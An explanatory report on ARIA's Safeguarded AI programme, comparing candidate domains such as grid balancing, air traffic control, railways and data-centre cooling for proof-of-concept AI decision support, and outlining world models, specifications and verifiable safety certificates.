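# AI decision support in grid balancing, air traffic control and similar narrow domains: proof-of-concept demonstrations and how they would be compared with existing operations

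## The proposed demonstration and the two control rooms

AI decision support for infrastructure is software that proposes or ranks actions for the people who run a service such as an electricity grid or a busy block of airspace. The human operator still makes the decisions and is responsible for them. These services attract researchers who want AI systems with firm safety guarantees, because engineers understand the physics, the rules are written down, and the control rooms have decades of records. Researchers can, at least in principle, check whether a new tool is better by comparing it with what the control room does today.

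The best-known plan for such a test comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a £59 million ARIA programme, proposed a proof-of-concept demonstration in "at least one narrow domain", where an AI tool, either advising people or acting by itself, would have to improve on existing operations in both performance and robustness. Existing operations are the people, software and procedures that together run the service now. Performance is how well they deliver it in ordinary conditions, for example at what cost or with how much delay. Robustness is how little performance and safety degrade when conditions depart from the ordinary in stated ways. Requiring both matters because it is often easy to run a system more cheaply by running it closer to its limits, which can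 make it less robust.

The thesis also called for a domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds in net present value, the sum of all future yearly gains with the later ones discounted. A small percentage saving on grid balancing could meet that criterion. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's power grid at £7 billion for 2022/23, a year of extreme gas prices. A tool that cut such a bill by 4% would save £280 million a year, or about £4 billion over twenty years when discounted at 3.5% a year. If a normal year costs half as much, the same tool would be worth about £2 billion.

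Dalrymple named four possible domains at the start of the document: balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials, and allocating radio beams and channels in 5G mobile networks. Airspace and traffic control appeared only in a longer list later on, with items such as epidemiology and weather prediction. Grid balancing and air traffic control both rely on a room of trained staff who act minute by minute to stay within numerical limits. Knowing what those staff do helps in judging whether software could do it better.

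### Inside a grid control room

A power grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) keeps them matched. Its engineers watch the frequency of the alternating current, which should be 50 hertz (cycles per second). When consumption exceeds generation, the shortfall is drawn from the kinetic energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. The frequency rises when generation exceeds consumption.

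The initial rate at which the frequency falls, in hertz per second, equals the shortfall multiplied by 50 and divided by twice the energy stored in the spinning machines. Suppose a power station producing 1,000 megawatts (MW) fails while the machines hold 150,000 megawatt-seconds. The frequency starts to drop at 1,000 × 50 / 300,000, or about 0.17 hertz per second. If nothing slowed the fall, it would pass the British legal limit of 49.5 hertz in three seconds.

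An engineer cannot diagnose a fault and telephone a power station in three seconds, so batteries and generators hold some capacity ready and release it automatically when they measure a change in frequency. The British industry calls this response. Reserve, which backs it up, consists of generators that can raise their output, or consumers that can cut their use, within minutes of an instruction. The control room's job is to have enough of both ready before a fault occurs, without paying for far more than it needs.

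A slide in Woodhouse (2026), drawn from NESO's plan for its markets, separates balancing the system, which means matching total supply to total demand, from securing it, which covers the heat limits of equipment, stability, voltage and restoration after a blackout. The most common problem is congestion, which arises from the heat limits. Power flows along every available path, regardless of the contracts between buyers and sellers, and a line that carries too much overheats and sags. A line is congested when the flow exceeds what it can carry, or would exceed it after a fault. Flows after a fault count because the N-1 rule requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component.

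In an ordinary case, two parallel lines might be carrying power from northern wind farms to southern cities on a windy evening. Each can carry 1,000 MW and is carrying 700 MW, so neither is overloaded. But if lightning took out one line, the other would have to carry all 1,400 MW. The N-1 rule therefore requires the engineer to reduce the combined flow to 1,000 MW while both lines are still working. She instructs a wind farm in the north to cut 400 MW and a gas plant in the south to add 400 MW. If the wind farm charges £60 per megawatt-hour to stop and the gas plant charges £100 to run, the precaution costs £64,000 an hour, though on most evenings lightning doesn't hit either line.

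A more capable tool could look for a cheaper option. If the surviving line can carry 1,200 MW for twenty minutes before it overheats, the engineer needs to move only 200 MW in advance, at £32,000 an hour, provided that another 200 MW can come off within twenty minutes of a fault. This saves money but adds a dependence on fast action after a fault. On a score that counted only money, it would be a clear improvement. ARIA requires better robustness as well as better performance, so the demonstration would also have to test whether the fast action works when a fault occurs.

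The existing operation that a new tool would be compared with is also changing. NESO's own "control room of the future" programme, Volta, applies machine learning to forecasting and to choosing which plants to run. Within a few years, the comparison may be between two AI tools, both supervised by engineers.

### Inside an en-route sector

En-route controllers manage aircraft during the cruising part of a flight, between the areas around airports. They divide the sky into sectors, which are blocks of airspace with fixed sides, a floor and a ceiling. Two people typically work a busy sector. One talks to the pilots, while the other agrees with controllers in neighbouring sectors where and at what height each aircraft will cross the boundary.

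The controller keeps aircraft separated by issuing clearances, which authorise a pilot to fly a certain route, height, heading or speed. The pilot reads each clearance back so that the controller can catch a mishearing. A common minimum separation in radar-controlled upper airspace is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough, so two aircraft a mile apart on the map are properly separated if one flies 1,000 feet above the other. Loss of separation occurs when both distances are below their minimums at the same moment. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, and most of the controller's skill lies in seeing conflicts early and resolving them with little disruption.

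For example, two airliners might be flying level at 35,000 feet on tracks that cross at a right angle, both at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. One is 64 miles from the crossing point and the other 60. Because their speeds are equal and their tracks cross at a right angle, the closest they will come is the difference between those two distances divided by the square root of two, which is 4 / 1.41, or 2.8 miles. They will reach that point in a little under eight minutes. The controller clears one of them to descend to 34,000 feet, which takes about a minute and resolves the conflict. She could also have turned one aircraft a few degrees to pass behind the other, which adds distance, or slowed it down, which takes longer to have an effect.

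She could also have waited. An error of half a minute in the predicted flying time moves one aircraft by 4 miles. If the true gap is 8 miles, the two would have passed 5.7 miles apart anyway, and the descent wasted fuel and a radio call. If it is zero, they would have reached the crossing point together. Waiting gives the controller better information and sometimes shows that no action is needed, but acting early is safer because it leaves more room to recover. A computer can do the geometry far faster than a person, but to improve on the controller, a tool must also be better at judging when a prediction is good enough to act on, across perhaps a dozen aircraft at once.

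Both control rooms work with safety margins. A breach of the N-1 rule does not black out a city, and a loss of separation is rarely a near-collision. The work can be measured by counting these breaches, which, unlike disasters, happen often enough to count.

### Advice, control and the stages of proof

ARIA's aim covered both decision support and autonomous control. A decision support tool recommends an action, such as cutting 400 MW at a named wind farm, and the engineer chooses whether to send the instruction. An autonomous system sends the instruction without anyone approving it. Grids have long used autonomous control to respond to changes in frequency, but it follows simple fixed rules that an engineer can read on one page. A learned system that chose among thousands of possible instructions would be harder to trust.

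Nora Ammann, who has since taken over the programme from Dalrymple, describes both kinds in its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. One example of certified decision support is a planning tool whose recommendations carry guarantees that others can check against a formal model. The automated version has a main controller, a monitor that watches it and a backup controller that can take over. The certificate has to cover the three working together.

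Whoever makes the decisions, a tool can be at one of three stages: proof of concept, pilot or routine deployment. A proof of concept shows that the tool can achieve a result under chosen conditions, usually in a simulator or on recorded data. A dispatch tool that beats the historical record on a thousand replayed winter evenings has passed this stage. A pilot puts the tool into the real service for a limited time and in a limited place, such as three months at one desk on the night shift, with the old method ready to take over. Routine deployment begins when the operator plans its staffing and reserves around the tool. The operator then relies on the tool every day, trains staff on it, maintains it and answers for it to a regulator.

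ARIA's documents use these words loosely, which makes it easy to overestimate what the programme promised. The machine-learning part of the 2024 thesis called for a learned controller that would beat "non-certified baselines" in simulation. These were other controllers without a safety proof, so beating them is a different achievement from beating a staffed control room. The applications part expressed a much more ambitious hope, for an organisation that maintained a production system in daily use. ARIA's call for application teams, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), fell between the two and used "pilot" for projects that would touch no live system. In these projects, teams would learn what customers need, find data or simulators, write simplified test problems and design the evaluations. Only a second phase would build a proof of concept and then a deployable product, with operational use by 2028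 as a stretch goal. The billions of pounds in the headline refer to full deployment, which is at least two stages beyond the demonstration promised in the same sentence.

### What became of the programme

The first phase went ahead, with ARIA offering £5.4 million for about ten teams. In April 2025 the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) put the number of teams at nine. One of them, SAGEflex, deals with electric cars, heat pumps and batteries in homes, at the outer edge of the grid. A central control room could not direct these devices one by one, so the Oxford team proposed to coordinate them through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many small programs learn by trial and error to act well together. The team joined because operators had declined to adopt such methods without safety guarantees. It undertook to deliver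 specifications, a graded series of test problems and a software platform for comparing solutions. This work fits a scoping phase and leaves the comparison with existing operations for later.

ARIA dropped the later part, in which a separate machine-learning team would have built the general method for the application teams to use. It had advertised a single £18 million grant for this work, with a deadline of 1 October 2025, but then stopped the competition. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that each of the previous year's leading AI models had exceeded his expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the intended abilities even without the grant, and he thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen no winner. The money went instead to the programme's tooling, the software for writing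 formal models and checking proofs about them.

ARIA then announced on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it would not open the planned second phase of applications work on cyber-physical systems, in which software acts on physical processes. That phase would have awarded a little over £8 million to between two and four teams. First-phase projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few of them.

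ARIA took this step because it concluded that the pace of progress had disproved a hypothesis behind the demonstrations, that developers might hold their most dangerous models back from open release. Beyond their use for the grid or the supply chain, the demonstrations were meant to show the world a safer way of releasing powerful AI, which made sense only if that hypothesis held. Customers would receive checked solutions to particular problems from behind a gatekeeper and never get open access to the AI model itself. The gatekeeper is a system that tests an AI agent's behaviour against a model of the domain and a safety specification. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on this approach has become less likely, so the programme now puts its effort into making society more resilient.

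The programme has reversed course and now starts with cybersecurity. The August 2024 call excluded verified software because the AI community already regarded it as possible and valuable, and reserved the money for physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call of May 2026, offers £20 million for verified software. Three to six teams build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and an independent team tries to break it every eight weeks. Power grids and air traffic control reappear in the new plan, but the AI would help protect their control rooms and take no part in their decisions. Dalrymple's leading example in the November interview was a formally verified firewall for the connections that such services used to run over dedicated wires and now run over the internet.

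None of the stated reasons for the change of direction was a failed test on a grid or in a control centre, so the change is weak evidence of whether the original demonstration would have succeeded. But one of the reasons bears on how hard it would have been. In the interview, Dalrymple gave faster feedback as an argument for information technology, because a team can attack a piece of software, repair it and attack it again within weeks. A grid operator has to wait for a severe winter to see how a tool performs in one, or trust a simulator. That was a serious handicap, because the programme had four years to run and those running it believed AI would change society sooner than expected.

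Grid balancing remains in the plan as a later aim. Ammann still names it among the uses that would follow if the tools succeed, with benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and an appendix lists energy dispatch and airspace management as possible applications. The timetable leaves little time for either. The programme is due to end at the close of 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications that year.

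By the autumn of 2026 the cybersecurity call was accepting proposals in quarterly rounds. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, gives 31 October as the next cut-off and 30 November as the notification date. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the newer version of the programme page, still says the first winners will be named "in the coming months" and mentions no new call for grids or airspace.

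## Which domains suit an early demonstration

ARIA has put cybersecurity ahead of physical infrastructure, but its criteria for choosing a domain would be useful to anyone else who attempted the demonstration. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple listed these criteria as seven features that a suitable domain was likely to have. ARIA was slightly stricter in its call for application teams and expected a domain to fit all seven.

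### The seven criteria

A suitable domain offers the same kind of problem at increasing sizes. Dalrymple described a progression from almost trivial cases, through cases that current methods solve routinely, to a size that would change the field if anyone could handle it. On a railway, two trains that must pass at one siding are a trivial case, a regional line is routine for today's software, and replanning a national network every minute would be new. Developers need the small cases to find their errors with little effort. Choosing the site of a country's only nuclear waste store doesn't meet this criterion because it has no small version to practise on.

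Scientists must also broadly agree on how the domain works, and engineers must be able to measure what matters in it. Choosing treatments for depression does not qualify, because researchers still disagree about the causes of the illness. Dalrymple wanted the difficulty to come from the number of parts in the system or, as a second choice, from slow computation.

The rules governing a domain can be known without the domain being predictable. A domain is predictable only if small errors in the starting measurements do not make the forecast useless. For example, a coin toss obeys Newton's laws, but nobody can measure the flick of a thumb precisely enough to predict how the coin will land.

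An early demonstration needs a domain that requires high trust, which limits the choice to safety-critical or mission-critical work, where unreliability keeps automation out. Film recommendations don't qualify, because a bad one does the viewer little harm and companies already use AI to make them. The domain also has to be free of bias, or the team needs a plan for dealing with it. Crime forecasting is therefore a poor choice, because police records partly reflect where officers chose to patrol. Dalrymple noted that a fully transparent model doesn't solve this, since its parameters and its structure can both be biased.

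The thesis required benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, while the later call required billions in total. These thresholds are nearly the same, because £100 million a year for twenty years is worth about £1.4 billion today at the 3.5% discount rate used earlier. Either threshold rules out a tool that would help only one factory.

The last criterion is an existing baseline, meaning an approximate or costly method already in use that a team can compare a new one against. In its call, ARIA planned to pay some customer organisations to take part, partly so that they would supply the information needed to establish this baseline. Planning a whole country's research spending would probably not meet the criterion, because there is no agreed method to compare with, although research planning is on Dalrymple's own list of candidates.

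None of the seven criteria covers the consequences of a mistake during the test. The trust criterion even favours domains where mistakes are serious, which are the hardest places to run a live experiment.

### Seven candidates compared

The table rates grid balancing, air traffic control and five other candidates against the criteria. "Strong" means the domain meets the criterion with little reservation, "fair" means some of its tasks meet it or a known difficulty remains, and "weak" means most of its tasks don't meet it. These ratings are rough judgements, and a specialist could move many of them by one step.

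| Domain | Graded sizes | Known | Predictable | Need for trust | Bias under control | Value | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid balancing | Strong | Strong | Fair: wind, sun and demand | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| En-route air traffic control | Strong | Fair: aircraft weight, pilots' intentions | Fair: good for minutes ahead | Strong | Strong | Fair: gains spread over many airlines | Fair: recordings omit controllers' reasons |
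| Railway traffic management | Strong | Strong | Fair: length of breakdowns | Strong | Fair: rival train companies | Fair: delay is hard to price | Strong |
| Mobile networks | Strong | Strong | Fair: sudden crowds | Weak, except for emergency calls | Fair: rural users | Strong | Strong |
| Pharmaceutical supply chains | Strong | Fair: each firm holds part of the data | Fair: sudden shortages | Strong | Fair: who gets scarce stock | Strong | Fair: practice differs by firm |
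| Clinical trials | Fair: few trials are alike | Weak: the drug's effect is the unknown | Fair | Strong | Weak: past trials left out many patients | Strong | Strong |
| Data-centre cooling | Strong | Strong | Strong | Fair: operators can switch back | Strong | Fair: large only across many sites | Strong |

A rating of "fair" can hide a serious difficulty. Heavier aircraft climb more slowly, but controllers usually don't know an aircraft's weight. If an aircraft might climb at anywhere from 1,500 to 2,500 feet a minute, its possible heights after four minutes span 4,000 feet, four times the minimum vertical separation. A tool that planned for the whole range would block a lot of airspace, while one that planned for the average would sometimes be wrong.

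Grids, railways and air traffic control get similar grades, and their operators have noticed the similarity. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe a joint workshop of operators from all three, held within AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for running such networks. In each domain, staff choose from a very large set of actions, against a deadline, with uncertain forecasts and several organisations to consult. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, found that railways and air traffic were the closest match, though the consequences of decisions were specific to each domain. A method that worked on trains would therefore be reasonable to try on aircraft, but it would need a new safety case.

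### Epidemics and weather as hard cases

Both ARIA documents also list epidemiology and weather prediction, which fit the criteria badly. Epidemiology falls short on the "known" criterion. Biologists understand the way many viruses spread, but nobody has a reliable model of how people will respond to a new restriction, and health services count only some infections.

Suppose 1,000 people fall ill each day, and each case infects the next people five days later. A restriction might reduce the average number infected by each case to 1.3 or to 1.1, depending on how many people obey it. After sixty days, or twelve rounds of infection, there would be about 23,000 new cases a day at 1.3 and 3,100 at 1.1, a range too wide for a health ministry to choose between policies. After one week, the figures would be about 1,440 and 1,140, which is close enough for planning hospital beds. The criteria are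 therefore better applied to individual tasks than to whole domains. ARIA's lists emphasise epidemics "under various intervention scenarios", which is the harder task.

Weather is the opposite case. Meteorologists know the physics and have dense measurements, but forecast errors grow. If errors double every two days, half a degree today becomes four degrees by the sixth day. By the tenth day the forecast is no better than the seasonal average, so the error doesn't reach the sixteen degrees that continued doubling would give.

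Even so, a learned system reached routine service early in weather forecasting. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its machine-learned model, AIFS, into operation alongside its physics-based one, and reported better scores on many measures. Forecasters can compare the two models every day, and a poor forecast does not itself operate any equipment. AIFS went into service without a certificate, and one covering a storm's position ten days ahead would have to allow for so much uncertainty that it would be of little use. The seven criteria therefore pick out domains where someone might prove that an AI tool is safe, but AI may well be useful sooner in domains that fail them.

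### Railway rescheduling

When a train breaks down or runs late, a dispatcher decides which trains wait, which overtake and which take another track. Swiss Federal Railways, whose network carries more than 10,000 trains a day, built Flatland, a simplified simulator of this task, with the competition platform AIcrowd. Its trains move across a grid of cells and cannot reverse, so two that meet head-on block each other for the rest of the run. Some also break down at random for 20 to 50 time steps.

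*Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which programs had eight hours to work through as many rail networks as they could, from easy to hard. The score for each network was roughly one minus the average share of the available time that trains took to arrive, with a train that never arrived counted as using all of it. With two trains and 100 time steps, if one train arrives at step 40 and the other never does, the score is 1 − (0.4 + 1)/2, or 0.3.

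The winner used conventional planning, which searches for collision-free routes for all the trains together. It brought 98.6% of them to their stations over 363 networks. The highest-scoring entry based on reinforcement learning managed 78.5% over 336 networks. Another learning entry reached 88.1% but got through only 229 networks, so it faced fewer of the hard ones. Conventional planning clearly outperformed learning in this contest, which was in the kind of well-modelled domain that the criteria favour.

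In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) have since tried to close the gap. They noticed that fewer than 15% of the forward moves in Flatland were departures, so a program that learned everything at once got little practice at deciding when to release a train. They gave that decision its own neural network and left routing to a second one. Both learned by imitating a slower search program that tries out future moves in the simulator. The team then tested the networks at five levels of difficulty, from 7 to 80 trains, with 50 random runs at each.

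The conventional planner that won in 2020 still got the most trains to their destinations on the two easiest levels. On busier networks the new method did best, and Castagna and colleagues report that it nearly doubled the number of arrivals. With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations and no more than 5% became stuck.

The older methods were at a disadvantage, however, because every train ran at full speed, which put about 64 of the 80 on the network at once. Under the mixed speeds they were designed for, the peak was about 46. Castagna and colleagues chose full speed because it makes the problem harder, and they plan to test mixed speeds later. Until they do, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the better method and how much from running every train at full speed. No railway would accept a service in which half the trains fail to arrive. The test compared programs on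 an overloaded toy network and included no human dispatcher.

*Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* (2026) uses a more realistic simulation of part of the Italian network, where trains from different companies share the tracks. After a disturbance, the trains organise their own movements, and a detailed simulator carries out the resulting plan. The plans were often very close to optimal, and the method outperformed a leading centralised algorithm. This is better evidence about real tracks than Flatland provides, but this study also compared the method with another program rather than with people.

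AI4REALNET, which paid for the work by Castagna and colleagues, also has designs for how dispatchers and software would share the job. Mussi and colleagues describe two. In one, the AI detects a problem, decides and acts, while a supervisor reviews its results and adjusts settings such as which trains have priority. In the other, the AI and the dispatcher both propose solutions and check each other's. The project has a budget of €4 million and runs until March 2027, according to Bessa in *AINETUS*. These designs may therefore still lead to trials with dispatchers.

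Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company is already piloting a train dispatching assistant in live use in six areas of Germany, each with 500 to 2,200 train journeys a day (Zieger and Richta, 2025, *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*). Its builders decided against relying on machine learning. The assistant takes a snapshot of the traffic and works out the possible routes and speeds for each train. A commercial optimisation program then looks for the plan with the least delay at passenger and freight stops, giving more weight to higher-priority trains. Planning about twenty minutes ahead is often enough.

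The program has 60 seconds to produce a plan, which goes forward only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible. Optimisation programs can show this without finding the best plan, because they calculate a limit that no plan can beat. If the best plan found so far has 110 minutes of weighted delay and the program has proved that no plan can have less than 100, the gap is 10/110, or about 9%, and the plan passes.

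Zieger and Richta give a legal reason for this choice. The company must not discriminate between the train operators that use its tracks, and it would be hard to explain why a learned system had put one operator's train behind another's. They do use machine learning for a smaller job, which is to predict a speed profile for trains where the previous plan no longer helps. The optimiser then starts its search near that profile. A bad prediction wastes time but cannot get an unsafe or unfair plan through, because the optimiser can discard it and the 10% test still applies.

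In the most advanced railway deployment, the dispatcher reads a recommendation in a separate window, finds the trains on the main screen and, if she agrees, telephones the signaller. When many conflicts arise at once, this takes too long and staff leave recommendations unused. The tool is therefore weakest in the conditions that matter most for a test of robustness. Zieger and Richta report mostly favourable feedback and an effect on daily operations. The deployment shows that dispatchers will work with such a tool, but Zieger and Richta give no figure for punctuality, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

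### Cooling and radio networks

In data-centre cooling, AI went from giving advice to controlling equipment automatically in about two years. Engineers traditionally use fixed rules to control the many settings of a cooling system's pumps, fans and chillers. In 2016, Evans and Gao of Google and DeepMind announced in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that neural networks trained on sensor records had cut the energy used for cooling at a live site by 40%. Total overhead, meaning all the energy that does not go to the computers, fell by 15%. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could discard settings that would break the site's limits.

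At first the system only recommended settings. Operators found that applying them took too much effort, and in 2018 Google let the system act directly. It chose new settings every five minutes, and the site's own control system checked them before applying them. Operators could take back control at any time. Google reported that savings rose from about 12% at launch to about 30% some months later, as the system gathered more data.

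These were company announcements about the company's own buildings, but later work supports the general finding, with smaller savings. Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran live experiments at two commercial sites and saved about 9% and 13%. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan and colleagues reported savings of 14% to 21% over 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, without breaching its safety limits. Their controller learned from past records, so it did not have to try out bad settings on real servers.

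Two thousand hours is less than three months, so a rare heatwave or a double equipment failure may never have occurred during the experiments. They still provide a better comparison with existing operations than anything in railways, because the old controller remained in place and researchers could compare energy use in the same building under each controller.

Radio networks have a similar advantage. A mobile mast often has several sets of radio equipment, one for basic coverage and the others for extra capacity at busy hours. The extra equipment uses power even when nobody is connected. If four units each draw 300 watts while idle, switching them off for six hours a night saves 7.2 kilowatt-hours per mast, provided that the software turns them back on before traffic returns. In 2025 Vodafone and Ericsson said that AI-driven sleep modes had cut the daily power use of 5G radio units by up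 to 33% at trial sites in London. That was the best case, and a simple timer that switched equipment off at midnight would have achieved some of the saving. ARIA listed a harder task, which was to allocate beams and channels in real time to use less transmitting power.

Cooling and radio engineers could run live experiments early because their mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. The damage from a wrong action is roughly the harm it does per hour, multiplied by the time until someone notices and undoes it. Servers warm up over minutes, sensors detect it, and the old controller can take over. A mast left in sleep mode too long slows some downloads until it is switched back on. In the German railway pilot, a bad recommendation that two people accepted could delay trains, but the signalling equipment would still prevent a collision. In air traffic control, the time to notice and undo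 a mistake is also short, but the harm could be so great that quick detection is not enough.

Evidence has accumulated fastest where the least trust is needed. A saving of 14% in a server hall shows that a learned controller can run physical equipment within limits for months, but that isn't enough reason for a grid operator to accept one. The experiment is safe in a server hall because it is possible to switch back to the old controller and wait, which may be too slow for a grid after a fault.

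### Medicine supply and clinical trials

Mistakes in a supply chain take much longer to appear. ARIA funded SAILS, a project led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH, to study how AI could help deliver medicines. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified the most promising uses of AI. It is now working with industrial partners. The interviews help establish what planners do today, which the baseline criterion requires. This is hard to find out when every firm works differently. The interviews are evidence of a need, but no comparison with existing operations has followed yet.

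A stock calculation shows what a comparison would have to include. A hospital supplier sells an average of 1,000 packs of a drug a week, forecasts each week's demand with a typical error of 200 packs, and waits nine weeks for a new delivery. If the weekly errors are independent, the typical error over nine weeks is 200 × √9, or 600 packs. To have a 98% chance of not running out, the supplier needs a safety stock of about 2.05 times that, or 1,230 packs.

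An AI tool that halved the forecasting error would halve the safety stock to 615 packs, saving money while keeping the same 98% on paper. But if the factory then shut for a week, the smaller stock would run out after about four days, whereas the old stock would have lasted the week. The tool would have improved performance by removing stock that also protected against events outside the forecast. The test would catch this only if the team wrote the factory closure into the specification. Relatedly, ARIA's call suggested that specifications for medicines should follow public-health outcomes rather than profits.

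The supplier would learn very little from running the new policy on one drug because, at 98% reliability and nine weeks per cycle, it would expect to wait more than eight years for one shortage. It could try the tool on hundreds of drugs at once, but then a single fault in the tool could affect all of them.

Clinical trials meet the criteria even less well, because a trial takes place only when doctors don't know whether a treatment works. Designing a trial, which includes deciding which patients to admit, is a narrower task with well-understood statistics. In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021) used the records of lung-cancer patients to imitate completed trials under different entry rules. They found rules that more than doubled the number of eligible patients on average without reducing the estimated benefit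 of the treatments. The method is cheap and harms nobody, but it relies on patients whose doctors chose which drug they received. If doctors gave the newer drug to fitter patients, it would appear more effective than it is, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove that bias.

AI can also make trials smaller. A model trained on past patients predicts how each new participant would fare without the treatment, and the analysts adjust for that prediction. The required number of patients is multiplied by one minus the square of the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, a trial that would have needed 1,000 patients needs 750. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency gave a favourable opinion on such a method from the company Unlearn.

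Because patients are still randomly assigned here, a poor prediction cannot by itself make a useless drug look good, but it can make the trial too small. If the correlation turned out to be 0.2, the trial would have needed 960 patients, and with the 750 it recruited it might miss a real benefit. By the time anyone could correct the design, the patients would have been enrolled and years would have passed, which is why trial designers prefer to test new methods on completed trials.

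### Whether easy domains make a fair test

A sceptic could object that a demonstration chosen by these criteria would not prove much for AI. When a system is well understood, predictable and measurable, engineers can usually write down its equations and solve them with an optimisation program. Flatland fits this pattern, and so does Deutsche Bahn's choice. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that traditional railway traffic systems already rely heavily on operations research, the field that developed these programs. An AI tool in such a domain might add little, or be credited with a gain that ordinary optimisation would have delivered.

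The main reply is that real networks can be too large for existing methods. Twenty trains can pass through a single bottleneck in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, and checking a billion of them a second would take 77 years. Optimisation programs avoid most of that work by ruling out whole groups of orders at once, but the computing time still tends to grow faster than the problem. Zieger and Richta have to divide the German network into areas and pass information between them, and they concede that the result may not be the best for the whole network. The upper steps of Dalrymple's ladder are meant for problems whose equations are known but which today's programs cannot solve in time.

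Learning can also speed up optimisation without replacing it. The German assistant's speed guesses already do this, and Bessa outlines another railway example, in which a fast planner and a slow, optimal one solve the same Flatland problem. The software measures the gap between the two plans and adjusts the weights on sections of track to bring the fast planner's routes closer to the optimal ones. If this works at scale, railways would get near-optimal plans at the fast planner's speed.

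Control rooms also make less use of optimisation than they could. Until the pilot, German dispatchers had software to detect conflicts but resolved them from experience. Zieger and Richta cite a 2019 study which found far more papers on railway optimisation than successful uses of it. A tool could therefore perform better than the existing operation but worse than an optimiser that no control room has installed. Both comparisons would be useful, but only the one with the optimiser would show whether the AI was responsible for the improvement. The objection is sound enough that any demonstration in these domains should include a well-tuned optimiser as a second baseline.

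The sceptic also doubts that a success would show much about harder domains. The criteria exclude domains where the science is unsettled or the forecasts fail, which are the ones where a mathematical model of the world is hardest to write. A safe, profitable grid controller would show that a proof is useful once engineers have a good model. It would be much weaker evidence about an AI system that runs a company or negotiates with people, where nobody knows how to list the possible harms, let alone calculate their probabilities.

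Dalrymple offered a partial answer in his most ambitious argument, in which the leading AI developers would agree to use powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He estimated that the agreement could hold if such systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime and the wait was under fifteen years. On that view, guarantees need to work in enough valuable domains, and most of the open-ended ones can wait. But under the same argument, guaranteed systems would eventually have to defend humanity against rogue AI, which is an extremely open-ended task. The 5% figure also comes from a simplified game-theoretic model, and nobody has shown that grids, railways and supply chains would provide that much value.

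Ammann's revised thesis is more gradual. She wants engineers to be able to model a wider range of systems, moving from fixed rules to probabilities and from pure software to physical equipment with learned parts. Success at each stage would be evidence about the next stage and weaker evidence about later ones. Researchers would therefore learn a fair amount about railways and water networks from a grid demonstration, but little about running a company. A second demonstration in a less tidy domain, such as medicine supply, would be better evidence of how far the method extends than repeating the first on a larger grid.

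## What makes a demonstration safeguarded

An ordinary trial of a dispatch tool shows how it performed on the evenings the team tested. ARIA also wanted its tool to come with a mathematical guarantee that would cover other evenings too.

The gatekeeper's checks would supply this guarantee even if the AI itself were too large for anyone to interpret. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general theory, in which the part that does the checking is called the verifier. Dalrymple turned the theory into a workflow in a thesis for ARIA.

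### From a world model to a certificate

The work starts with the world model, a mathematical description of how the controlled system behaves. For a grid, it would contain a map of the lines and generators, the equations for power flow, the rating of each line (the most it can carry), and the faults that might occur. Engineers know how often some faults happen, such as those caused by lightning, because they have decades of records. They may have no such records for a new type of battery. In that case the model contains a range of possible behaviours without probabilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

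Dalrymple expected AI models to draft much of this description from scientific papers, measurements and conversations with engineers. People would review every change before it entered the shared version. A neural network trained to imitate the grid would be a poor substitute because nobody could read it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank such black-box simulators near the bottom of their scale of world models, below models that human experts have fully audited and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. One system can mix several kinds, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

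The next requirement is a specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they may be. An example in Dalrymple's thesis requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Comparing with doing nothing excludes harm from a storm, but it works poorly for a grid. If a balancing tool ignored a dangerously overloaded line, the same people would lose power as if it had done nothing, so no harm would count under the specification. A grid demonstration would do better to compare the tool with what the existing control room would have done.

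Another AI model then searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification within the world model. If the search fails, it may still produce a counterexample, such as a combination of weather and demand in which the controller overloads a line. Developers can add that case to the controller's training and try again.

A successful search produces a certificate, which a simple program can check. Certificates are useful because finding a proof is often much harder than checking it. For example, discovering that 8,051 is not prime takes some searching, but anyone with the certificate "83 × 97" can confirm it with one multiplication.

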